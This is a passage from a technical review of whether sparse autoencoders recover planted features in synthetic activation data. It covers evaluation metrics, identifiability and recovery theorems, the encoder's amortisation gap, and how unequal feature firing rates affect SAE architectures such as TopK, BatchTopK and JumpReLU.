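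Chanin showed this separation with another control, an SAE whose decoder directions had been shuffled so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. Its reconstructions are nonsense, but its MMCS, MCC and uniqueness on planted features would be identical to the original's, because they depend only on the set of decoder columns, which shuffling doesn't change. On Gemma 2 2B, the shuffled SAE's sparse-probing accuracy was also nearly the same as the original's (0.857 against 0.858), because probing uses only the latents and not the decoder. However, its score on a test that edits facts through the latents fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

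On planted data the experimenter can check the encoder directly, since the record shows which features were on in every sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the planted feature closest to its decoder direction and treat the latent as a detector of that feature:

- Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really on.
- Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fired.
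- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

Suppose a feature is on in 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires on 150 samples, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90/150 = 0.6, recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.72. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare features. It is 99.3% here, but a latent that never fires would get 99%.

F1 can mislead too. It ignores how strongly a latent fires, so the systematic underestimate of activations caused by an L1 penalty doesn't lower the score as long as the latent still fires. It also counts every firing above zero, however faint, so a latent that responds strongly to its feature and very weakly to some others can have poor precision, even though a slightly higher threshold would fix this. And because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over latents, an SAE in which every latent perfectly detects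 the same feature would score 1, so F1 has to be reported with uniqueness.

The two kinds of score can disagree in ordinary training. Chanin found that MCC and F1 do not always peak at the same L0, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that a standard SAE encoder must make some errors even when its dictionary is perfect. As an upper reference point, Chanin built an oracle whose decoder contains the 4,096 most frequent planted directions and whose encoder returns their exact strengths, so it scores 1.0 on both MCC and F1. Comparing a score of, say, 0.6 with the scores of a random dictionary and this oracle makes it much easier to interpret.

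### Matched directions with silent latents

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested how often a latent with the right direction fails to fire, using a very small network that compressed 32 inputs into 8 numbers and reconstructed them. Each input was zero 95% of the time and otherwise lay between 0 and 1, and errors on earlier inputs counted more. The network dropped the ten least important inputs and stored the other 22. Bal didn't choose the feature directions but could read them from the network's weights, so the true directions were still known exactly.

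Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-number activations, using two settings. One kept 4 latents per sample, and the other, a deliberately poor one, kept 13. On average only about one of the 22 stored inputs is on at a time, so even the better setting kept more latents than it typically needed. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. Over three training runs, the better setting recovered all 22 features and the poor one recovered 11% of them.

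The chance floor is high here because there are only 8 dimensions. The formula gives an impossible value above 1, but under the exact distribution, the best absolute cosine among 128 random directions averages about 0.83. Roughly 11% of features would have an absolute cosine above 0.90 with at least one random direction. The poor SAE therefore did no better on this score than an untrained dictionary.

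For each feature, Bal took the latent with the closest direction and intervened on it in two ways:

- Ablation: show the SAE inputs on which only that feature is on, set the latent to zero, and pass the result through the network's output stage. The specificity is the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs.
- Steering: take inputs on which the feature is off, force the latent on, and measure the rise.

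Bal also recorded how often the latent fired across 500 samples containing the feature. If the latent never fired, Bal called the match causally inert, since removing one that is already zero changes nothing.

In the original experiment, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the ablation specificity was 0.66 across both SAEs, so closer matches tended to have more specific effects. For the better SAE, the median specificity was 169, and 2 of the 22 matched latents were inert. For the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert and the median specificity was zero.

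Bal's abstract wrongly describes those 17 as up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar, and Shi and colleagues repeat the error in their survey. The 77% is 17 of all 22 best matches, good or bad, and only one of them was above 0.90, at 0.92. It isn't surprising that a latent pointing in the wrong direction fails to fire.

Bal's second run, with fixed random seeds and single-threaded training, gives a fairer count:

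| | SAE keeping 4 latents | SAE keeping 13 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of those, latent never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Correlation of cosine with log specificity, where the latent fires | 0.86 | 0.47 |

In the better SAE, 9% of the recovered features were inert, compared with 17% in the poor one. Cosine similarity also predicted causal effect less well in the poor SAE, where a researcher would most need a reliable score.

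The inert matches arose because absolute cosine ignores sign. Those in the better SAE had absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The network had saved space by storing some pairs of features in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998 in one case, and the SAE learned a single latent for the line each pair shared. Its encoder passes only positive values, so the latent fired every time for one feature of the pair and never for the other, but the absolute cosine counted both as recovered. All five inert matches in the second run were of this kind. A better SAE would not remove them, because it would only learn the shared line more exactly.

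Keeping the sign of the cosine would have rejected all five. Bal's results are therefore strong evidence against using the absolute cosine for SAEs with non-negative latents, but weaker evidence against matching by direction in general. The remaining evidence for a close match with a silent latent is the feature at 0.92 in the first run, and one at 0.924 that crossed the threshold only when Bal repeated the second run on a Windows machine. Its latent was narrowly missing the 13 places, so rounding differences between machines were enough to change the count.

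The antipodal pairs also showed that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but still good for steering it precisely. Forcing one of these shared latents to a negative value, which its encoder would never produce, raised the silent feature's output 310 times as much as the other features' outputs.

The study covers only 22 features and two SAEs, with one training run each in the second experiment. It also tests each feature alone, whereas features in real activations would compete for places in the TopK. Bal also tried the audit on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts and estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. With the match threshold lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography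 and law. Because the concept directions were estimates, it is unclear whether the SAE had merged these concepts or the estimated directions were too similar.

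## When is recovery possible in principle?

A trained dictionary can miss the planted features for three reasons. The activations may contain too little information to determine the features. They may contain enough, but another dictionary may have a lower training loss. Or the planted dictionary may have the lowest loss, but training may fail to find it. Recovery can be equally poor in all three cases, but better optimization helps only in the third. Theorists have mostly studied these possibilities separately, and much of their work predates SAEs for language models.

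### Do the activations determine the features?

No amount of data determines a dictionary completely. Reordering the features leaves every activation the same, as does doubling a direction's length while halving its strengths, or reversing both the direction and the sign of its strengths. Experimenters fix the scale by giving every direction length 1. SAEs also fix the sign, since their latents are normally never negative. For methods that allow negative strengths, Schnass (2013) notes in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* that K features have 2ᴷ × K! equivalent dictionaries. For the 50 features in Aharon and colleagues' test, that is about 3 × 10⁷⁹. Theorists call a dictionary identifiable if the data rule out every dictionary that isn't equivalent to it.

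Two features that always fire together are not identifiable. Suppose d₁ and d₂ fire only as a pair, and one sample has them at strengths 3 and 2. Then

3d₁ + 2d₂ = 5d₁ + 2(d₂ − d₁)

so a dictionary with d₂ − d₁ in place of d₂ rebuilds the sample with the same number of active latents. The same substitution works on every other sample, and the strengths stay positive. A single sample containing d₂ alone would expose it, because the altered dictionary needs two latents there and the planted one needs only one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give such pairs as the reason why every recovery theorem has to assume something about how features occur.

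Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the planted dictionary is unique under these conditions:

- Each sample is an exact sum of at most k features, without noise.
- No activation has two different explanations that use k or fewer features each. This holds if any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, which takes at least 2k dimensions.
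- Every possible set of k features turns up in at least k + 1 samples, with independent random strengths.
- The rival dictionary has as many directions as the planted one and also uses at most k per sample.

With probability 1, the only rivals that fit the data are then the planted dictionary itself and its reordered or rescaled versions.

Geometry makes this plausible. If only one feature is on at a time, the samples lie on lines through the origin, one line per feature. An alternative dictionary with the same number of directions, using one per sample, must have a direction along each line. If two features are on at a time, the samples from each pair of features fill a plane, and some pair of directions in the alternative dictionary must span that plane. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in a single line, the direction of feature 1. The full proof must also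 rule out dictionaries that split one plane's samples among several pairs of directions, so it needs several samples of every combination of features.

The six-feature example from earlier, with four directions along the axes and two diagonals, breaks the condition about double explanations. There

d₅ + d₆ = (1, 0, 1, 0) = d₁ + d₃

so the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) doesn't reveal which pair produced it. This confusion needs exactly equal strengths, so samples with random strengths would almost never run into it, but the theorem no longer applies. Random directions avoid the problem, since any four of them in 4 dimensions are independent with probability 1.

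The theorem's guarantee requires far more samples than anyone uses. For 50 features with three active per sample, it requires four samples of each of the 19,600 possible combinations, or 78,400, while Aharon and colleagues generated 1,500. For 3,200 features with 20 active, it requires about 10⁵³. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem guarantees a unique answer when data are plentiful but gives little idea of how few samples would be enough.

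It also compares only dictionaries of equal size, although nobody knows how many features a real network has. Peng and colleagues let the size vary. They assume that the planted dictionary has M directions and uses at most K per input, that the inputs thoroughly cover every set of K features, and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. They prove that any other dictionary that meets the same no-cancelling condition and fits the data exactly must use at least K directions on some input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions can exist, but to fit the data exactly it must use at least 2K of them on some input, twice the planted dictionary's maximum.

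### Is the loss lowest at the planted features?

These theorems apply to exact fits with a hard limit on the number of active features. Training usually minimises a combination of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty instead, and the planted dictionary may not minimise that objective.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied the L1 version, which seeks the dictionary whose strengths have the smallest total size among all dictionaries that rebuild the samples exactly. They proved that if the features are nearly at right angles, and each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise follows a normal distribution, then the planted dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that any small change to it increases the total. About CK log K samples are enough for K features, where C depends on how sparse the data are. This requirement grows far more slowly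 with K than Hillar and Sommer's; for 50 features, K ln K is 196. The result also allows samples in which many features fire at once.

The proof has two large limitations for studying superposition. It covers only dictionaries with as many features as dimensions, although *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more features. It also shows only that the planted dictionary is a local minimum, and there may be others. Gribonval and Schnass mapped the objective over all dictionaries for two features in two dimensions. Each feature was on 70% of the time, so about half the samples contained both, yet the only local minima were the planted dictionary and its reordering. They left open whether this holds in higher dimensions.

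K-SVD minimises squared error while limiting the number of features used per sample. If this limit is at least the true number and there is no noise, the planted dictionary has zero error, the lowest possible. If the limit is too low, a wrong dictionary can have lower error than the planted one, even in the easiest geometry, where the planted directions are at right angles. Schnass showed this with a small counterexample in which each sample contains two random features with strengths of +1 or −1, but the learner may use only one direction per sample.

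The learner captures half of the sample whichever of the two features it picks. If the learned copy of d₂ is tilted slightly towards d₁, the error does not increase on samples that contain d₂ and a third feature, because the learner can use the third feature's direction instead. On samples that contain d₁ and d₂ with the same sign, the tilted direction captures more than before. The tilted dictionary therefore has a lower error, so the cap alone leads the learner to blend d₁ and d₂, although nothing in the data favours that pair.

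Schnass then proved that the planted dictionary is a local optimum when one feature in each sample is clearly stronger than the rest. For a cap of one, with directions spread evenly through the space, the condition is

c₁ > c₂ + 2μ(c₁ + c₂ + …)

where the c's are the sizes of the strengths in descending order and μ is the largest cosine between two planted directions. With N samples instead of infinitely many, the optimum lies within a distance of the planted dictionary that shrinks like the fourth root of N, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

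*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no offsets, no sparsity term and the same weights in encoder and decoder. It assumes that overlapping features have negative cosines, like the three arrows at 120° described earlier or pairs of opposite directions. It shows that the planted directions minimise the loss in that setting, but the latents can still be wrong. For example, if d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0, −1) have strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature, d₂, then appears weaker than d₁, and the second strongest, d₃, appears absent.

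No other method could do better on this sample, although Cui and colleagues present the failure as a limit of SAEs. The readings (0.5, 0.2) rebuild the activation perfectly, and the network would produce the same values if d₂ had strength 0.2 and d₃ were off. The information was lost when the two opposite features were added together. The paper's theorem for very sparse data fits this interpretation. As features become so rare that no two are ever on together, the planted directions become the only solution for an SAE with exactly as many latents as features, and the SAE recovers the strengths exactly.

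### What if the dictionary is too small?

A dictionary for a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features, so no exact fit exists. Peng and colleagues' main theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let T(m) be the combined firing rate of all features except the m that fire most often. A dictionary with m latents contains a close match for every feature whose firing rate is at least C × T(m), for some constant C that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary.

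Their intuition comes from an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could shorten their descriptions by using one word for the combination. But to describe a tree alone, they would need another word meaning "without the sidewalk", and then they might as well have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

The guarantee is modest. If firing rates follow a power law with an exponent of 2, it covers on the order of √m features, or roughly 100 for a dictionary of 10,000, although Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations. The theorem has several further conditions:

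- Every sample has exactly K active features, and the learner uses the right K.
- For any two features, each sometimes fires without the other.
- Strengths vary smoothly, without gaps or pile-ups at particular values.
- The learned directions must not come close to cancelling one another out.
- The dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

The theorem's condition on the loss matters most. Peng and colleagues suppose that SAEs meet it in practice, but they also let strengths depend on the activation in any way, whereas an SAE computes them in one simple step. If that step loses a lot of accuracy, an SAE's loss may be far from the best possible, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

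### Does training get there?

When there are as many features as dimensions, the dictionary is a square matrix with an inverse. Each feature's strength is then a fixed combination of the activation's coordinates, so the learner can look for combinations that are zero on most samples. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that on the order of n log n samples determine the strengths of n features. They also designed an algorithm that provably recovers both the dictionary and the strengths in a reasonable time if the strengths are sparse enough. This approach doesn't work under superposition, because a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse.

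*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) addresses the harder case. It analyses simple methods that, like Olshausen and Field's, alternate between estimating the strengths and adjusting the dictionary. Some of these would run on a simple neural network. If the planted directions are nearly at right angles, one of the algorithms works almost up to the limit beyond which no method could recover sparse strengths. Earlier algorithms that came as close to the limit needed exponential time.

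O'Neill and colleagues point out that proofs for shallow autoencoders, which include SAEs, often assume that the weights start close to the correct solution. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a more direct result. Its SAE training rule, Bias Adaptation, provably finds all the features under a statistical model with more features than dimensions. This guarantee covers only that rule and that model, so we can infer little from it about the L1 and TopK SAEs that most researchers train.

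Ordinary methods can settle on wrong answers. Pali and Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, studied failures of an alternating method that picks a few directions for each sample, then updates the directions by averaging the residuals. They planted 48 features in 32 dimensions, a larger version of the six-feature example, with 32 features along the axes and 16 whose entries all have the same magnitude. Each sample combined two features of similar strength and some noise. In ten runs from random starts, each with 25 rounds of 20,000 fresh samples, the method found 46 of the 48 features in four runs and 44 in the other six.

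Features always went missing in pairs. In place of each pair, the dictionary contained one equal blend of the two and one duplicate of a feature it had already found. These failures barely lower MMCS. A dictionary that recovers 44 features exactly and matches four at a cosine similarity of about 0.71 scores 0.98.

Such a dictionary seems to be stable because the errors cancel. Suppose one learned direction is an equal blend of d₂ and d₃. When d₂ fires, the blend picks it up and leaves an error along d₂ − d₃. When d₃ fires, the error points the opposite way. On average these errors don't move the blend toward either feature, and the duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary is hardly ever chosen for these samples, so it doesn't move either. Pali and Schnass ran a simple clustering step on the leftover errors, which recovers d₂ − d₃, and replaced the duplicate with that direction. The blend and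 the new direction then separate within a few rounds, each matching one of the two features. In their experiments with synthetic data, this always led to full recovery, while random replacements did worse. They didn't test SAEs trained by gradient descent, which could get stuck in different ways.

### Assumptions a real network could break

Between them, the theorems depend on properties that the experimenter can build into synthetic data but can't check in a language model:

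- The number of active features has a hard limit, or the strong features stand out clearly from the rest. A real activation could contain a few strong features and hundreds of faint ones.
- Features occur in many different combinations. In text, some combinations never occur, and a feature for one programming language may never fire without a feature for code.
- The directions are well spread. Bal's small network stored some features in nearly opposite directions, which breaks Hillar and Sommer's condition, although a rule against negative strengths repairs it as long as the two never fire together.
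- The learner knows how many features there are, or how many are active.
- Each feature is a single direction with a strength.

The theorems give sufficient conditions for recovery, and few come with a proof that recovery fails when those conditions aren't met. If a network violates one of them, the guarantee no longer applies, but a method might still find the network's features.

### Right directions, wrong strengths

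Even with a perfect dictionary, the feature strengths still have to be estimated. As in the calculation for Sharkey and colleagues' SAEs, an L1 penalty lowers the estimated strength of a feature that fires alone by half the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1, a feature of strength 2 is estimated at 1.5, the value of x that minimises (2 − x)² + x. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this because their sparsity rules don't penalise activation size. Another fix is to use the L1 penalty only to decide which latents are on, then refit their values without it, which gives 2 again.

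The encoder imposes a more basic limit. An SAE computes all its latents in one step, by multiplying the activation by a matrix and setting negative results to zero. O'Neill and colleagues proved that no encoder of this kind can return the right strengths for every sparse combination of features if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be on together. They call the resulting error the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one general rule instead of doing a separate calculation for each sample.

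The proof is short. Consider how much each feature, at strength 1, adds to each latent before the encoder removes negative values:

1. Feature 1 on its own must give latent 1 a reading of exactly 1.
2. Feature 2 on its own must leave latent 1 off, so its contribution to latent 1 is zero or negative.
3. With both on, latent 1 must still read 1. The contributions simply add up, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero.
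4. The same holds for every pair, so each feature must affect its own latent and no other.

With 16 features, that requires 16 independent signals, but an activation with 8 dimensions can carry only 8. The three arrows at 120° are a smaller example of the same problem. Each active feature adds −0.5 to the other two latents, which does no harm when only one feature is on but halves both readings when two are on.

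The theorem defines recovery as finding the exact feature strengths for every possible combination of features. It doesn't rule out an encoder that is nearly right on most samples, and it doesn't estimate the size of the errors. It also doesn't apply to encoders with more layers or to methods that improve their estimate in several steps.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 8 dimensions and 16 features, exactly 3 of them active. They matched features to latents, then scored the estimated strengths by their correlation with the true ones.

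- When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, an encoder with one wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's.
- When they supplied the true dictionary, multilayer encoders scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimising the strengths separately for each sample did best.
- When the methods had to learn both, sparse coding, which optimises the strengths for each sample throughout training, scored over 10% higher than the others on strengths. Sparse coding and the multilayer encoders both beat the SAE by about 10% on directions.

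In a larger version of the first test, with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active, the SAE's disadvantage was slightly bigger.

Two details of the design complicate the comparison. First, the strengths followed a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. Sparse coding as the paper defines it can return negative strengths and an SAE can't, which may explain part of sparse coding's lead. The multilayer encoders end in the same kind of nonlinearity as the SAE, so their advantage over it is easier to interpret. Second, the methods that had to learn everything trained on only 1,024 samples. Hillar and Sommer's theorem would require 2,240 here, so this part of the test also reflects how well each method handles scarce data.

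### Solving for the strengths one sample at a time

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) tested on a larger scale how much of the recovery error comes from the encoder. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 60 features active on average, and generated a million samples for each setting. They trained SAEs in the usual way, then froze the learned dictionaries and recalculated the feature strengths for each sample with an iterative solver. The table covers features that all fire equally often. The directions column gives the average cosine between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching, and the last two columns give the correlation between recovered and true strengths.

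| SAE | Planted features | Directions | Strengths from the encoder | Strengths from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
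| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The solver removed most of the remaining error when the directions were nearly right, so the encoder had caused that part, but the solver hardly helped when the directions were wrong. The TopK SAE learned almost nothing in the largest setting, since 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would already reach a cosine of about 0.16 by the chance formula given earlier.

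Choi and colleagues suspected that inaccurate strengths during training also lead to inaccurate directions, because each update to the dictionary uses the current strengths. For each batch, their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), solves for the strengths under an L1 penalty instead of using an encoder, refits the active ones without the penalty, and then updates the dictionary. To prevent duplicates, it also penalises pairs of very similar directions that are active on the same sample.

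ConSDL recovered both the directions and the strengths of the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested, which combined four numbers of features with four degrees of inequality in firing rates. The SAEs did well only with fewer features and more equal rates. This result separates the possible causes of failure better than any of the theorems. Since ConSDL found the features, the samples contain enough information to recover them, so the SAEs' failures on the same data must come from their loss, encoder or training.

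It is less clear which of ConSDL's three changes matters most, because Choi and colleagues removed them one at a time only on real networks. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, ConSDL without refitting or the similarity penalty left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead and explained 69% of the variance. Adding only refitting revived all the dead latents and raised the explained variance to 92%, but more than 3,000 directions were duplicates until the similarity penalty removed them. So per-sample solving alone is not enough at this scale. It also takes more compute during training, and Choi and colleagues haven't tried it on models with billions of parameters. All 16 synthetic settings have random directions and features that the generator switches on independently, so they don't test the harder patterns of co-firing.

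### How many active features fit?

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gives a rough check on whether a setting is feasible. If the directions are known and behave like random ones, K active features out of N are recoverable when the number of dimensions is at least

C × K ln(N/K)

for some constant C. The logarithm appears because the number of possible sets of K features grows roughly as e to the power K ln(N/K), and the activation has to carry enough information to tell them apart. Adding more features therefore costs little, while making more of them active at once costs a lot. The table applies the rule with C = 1.

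| Setting | Active features | Total features | K ln(N/K) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | 3 | 50 | 8.4 | 20 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 5 | 512 | 23.1 | 256 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, small | 3 | 16 | 5.0 | 8 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large | 20 | 1,000 | 78.2 | 200 |
| Choi and colleagues, fewest features | 60 | 3,072 | 236.1 | 768 |
| Choi and colleagues, most features | 60 | 12,288 | 319.3 | 768 |
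| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 3,200 | 101.5 | 100 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 34 | 16,384 | 210.0 | 768 |

The rule of thumb leaves out the constant C, which depends on the recovery method and on how much error is acceptable. If C were 2, O'Neill and colleagues' small setting would need 10 dimensions but has 8, and Korznikov and colleagues' setting would need about twice the dimensions it has. The other six settings would still have enough. The rule also assumes that the directions are known, and recovery is harder when the method has to learn them too.

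Korznikov and colleagues' data are therefore borderline. Recovery is not strictly impossible, because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are independent, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem would cover up to 50 active features given a complete set of samples. But the theorem places no limit on computing time, and a practical method may need more dimensions. The near-total failure of SAEs on these data could be due to the SAEs or to having too few dimensions. Choi and colleagues' results don't settle which, since all their settings have at least twice as many dimensions as the rule requires with C = 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has more than three times the required number, so poor scores there are harder to blame on a lack of dimensions.

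## What happens when some features fire far more often than others?

In a text corpus, a feature for English prose may fire on most words, while one for an obscure disease may fire on a handful in a million. Most of the tests and theorems above instead give every feature a similar chance of firing. When the rates differ widely, SAEs tend to learn the frequent features and miss the rare ones, largely because they are trained to minimise reconstruction error.

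### What learning a feature saves

Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature of strength c. Samples without the feature lose nothing. On each sample with it, the reconstruction lacks an arrow of length c, which adds c² to the squared error. If the feature fires at rate p, learning it lowers the average error by about

p × (average of c²)

The exact saving is a little smaller because other latents can partly reconstruct the feature when its own latent is missing. A latent whose cosine with the feature is s captures a share s² of the feature's squared strength. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with it and captures about 12%.

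In their test with unequal rates, Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's rate from a log-uniform distribution between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2, which gives equal weight to every tenfold step in the range. All features draw their strengths from the same distribution, so their savings differ only through their rates:

| Feature | Firing rate | Appears once in | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
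| Top of the range | 0.063 | 16 samples | 0.31% |
| Median | 0.00045 | 2,240 samples | 0.002% |
| Bottom of the range | 0.0000032 | 316,000 samples | 0.00002% |

Learning the most frequent feature reduces the loss 20,000 times as much as learning the rarest. If the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, the size of this reduction largely determines which features get a latent.

The argument is weaker when the dictionary has a latent for every feature, as it did in this test. An L1 penalty and the saving in reconstruction error both apply only when the feature fires, so its firing rate cancels out and a rare feature is as worth representing as a common one. But two other factors still make rare features harder to learn.

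Plain gradient descent learns rare features more slowly, because it updates a decoder column only on samples where the column's latent is active. If one feature fires 20,000 times less often than another, its column moves 20,000 times more slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analyse this slowdown and derive a learning rule that removes it. For a single feature, the rule amounts to dividing the column's step by the feature's firing rate. On synthetic data, their method found rare features with few misses or false alarms, and it needed far fewer samples than ordinary SAEs or versions of the method without the correction. The 20,000-fold figure probably overstates the slowdown for most SAEs, because researchers usually train them with Adam, which enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients.

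The other obstacle is that a spare latent can lower the loss without representing a rare feature. Two independent features at the top of the frequency range fire together on 0.4% of samples, nine times as often as the median feature fires. A latent pointing midway between them can represent both. When a sample has more active features than the number of latents the SAE may use, this leaves a latent available for another feature. A dictionary that uses some latents for common pairs and omits some rare features could therefore have a lower loss than the planted dictionary.

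### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAEs favorable conditions, except that the activation space was small. The SAEs had one latent per feature, 3,200 in all, and a target L0 of 20, the true average. They were trained on the equal-rate data described earlier and on data with the log-uniform rates, and a feature counted as recovered at the researchers' usual threshold of 0.8.

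| SAE | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |

They also tried a Matryoshka SAE, which sorts its latents into nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. When all features fired at equal rates, it recovered one of them (0.03%). With unequal rates, it found slightly more medium-frequency features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most frequent ones. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance with equal rates and 71% with unequal rates. With unequal rates, all four recovered almost exclusively frequent features.

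The paper's abstract reports the 9% figure and concludes that SAEs fail at their core task. The TopK results, which are in an appendix, don't fit that conclusion. TopK's 99.9% also shows that 100 dimensions are enough to recover these features when the firing rates are equal, which the compressed-sensing estimate left open. So the near-total failure of the other three SAEs on the same data must come from the SAEs or their training.

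BatchTopK and JumpReLU did better when features fired at unequal rates. With equal rates, each feature appeared once in 160 samples, and these SAEs found almost none of them. If the 297 features that BatchTopK found with unequal rates were the most frequent ones, each appeared at least once in 40 samples. On the same assumption, the 43% of features that TopK found would include some that appear only about once in 1,100 samples.

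### Two averages of the same result

Explained variance weights each feature by how often it fires, while the share of features recovered counts them all equally. Under the log-uniform rates, the most frequent 10% of features produce 63% of all firings, and the rarest half produce 0.7%. The table assumes that each SAE found the most frequent features, which is close to what happened.

| SAE | Share of features recovered | Share of all firings from those features |
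|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 9% | 60% |
| JumpReLU | 7% | 50% |

By this count, it is not very surprising that BatchTopK explained 71% of the variance after recovering 9% of the features. The equal-rate result is much stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions. The two averages agree there, so an SAE that had found only three features should have explained about 0.1% of the variance through them, but it explained 67% using other directions.

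The two averages can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. If one dictionary contains only the most frequent 10% of the features and another contains only the other 90%, the second scores higher when features count equally (90% to 10%), but the first scores higher when they are weighted by frequency (63% to 37%). The weighted average is more useful for judging how well a dictionary accounts for a typical activation. The unweighted average is more relevant when searching a network for a feature that only matters in unusual situations, though a plot of recovery against firing rate would be better than either for that purpose.

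### Why did TopK do better?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler activation rule may be more stable on this data. They discount TopK's success because, on a language model, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones. That result is relevant to whether TopK works on language models, but it can't explain why TopK beat BatchTopK on the planted features.

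BatchTopK limits the total number of active features in a batch, while TopK limits the number in each sample. BatchTopK's limit suits the planted data better, because the number of active features per sample has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only about 9% of samples have exactly 20. TopK's limit is wrong on most samples, so its better results can't come from matching the data more closely. The limit may still help training, for example by preventing a few samples with large activations from taking active features away from other samples, but this experiment doesn't test that.

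Results from other tests suggest that a hard limit is useful but not sufficient:

- On Choi and colleagues' equal-rate data, TopK's directions were nearly right with 3,072 features but barely better than chance with 12,288. By the compressed-sensing rule, these data are easier than the 100-dimensional data on which TopK succeeded.
- In Bal's small network, TopK's recovery fell steadily between the two settings described earlier, 4 and 13 latents. It was 53% with 6 latents and 23% with 9, while reconstruction improved at each step. With only 8 dimensions, 9 or more latents can rebuild almost any activation exactly, so a limit that high hardly constrains the dictionary.
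- An L1 SAE at the same sparsity as Bal's best TopK SAE recovered 77% of the features, so most of the recovery there didn't need a hard limit.

The first of these results is the hardest to fit to a simple explanation. ConSDL recovered the features from the same samples, so TopK may have missed them because it made only five passes through the data or because of its settings.

A later version of Korznikov and colleagues' paper tests whether TopK's lead was peculiar to their data. They ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, the 768-dimensional benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which features are also correlated:

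| SAE | MMCS, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

TopK did best again, which is evidence that its success was not an artifact of the first experiment. TopK at k = 20 and BatchTopK at k = 100 explained nearly the same share of the variance, but TopK learned clearly better directions. The scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. A dictionary of 3,200 latents, as in the first experiment, could match at most a fifth of the benchmark's 16,384 features, which would limit an average over features to about 0.3. The higher scores must therefore be averages over latents or come from much wider dictionaries.

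### Do the 100 dimensions and the 0.8 threshold matter?

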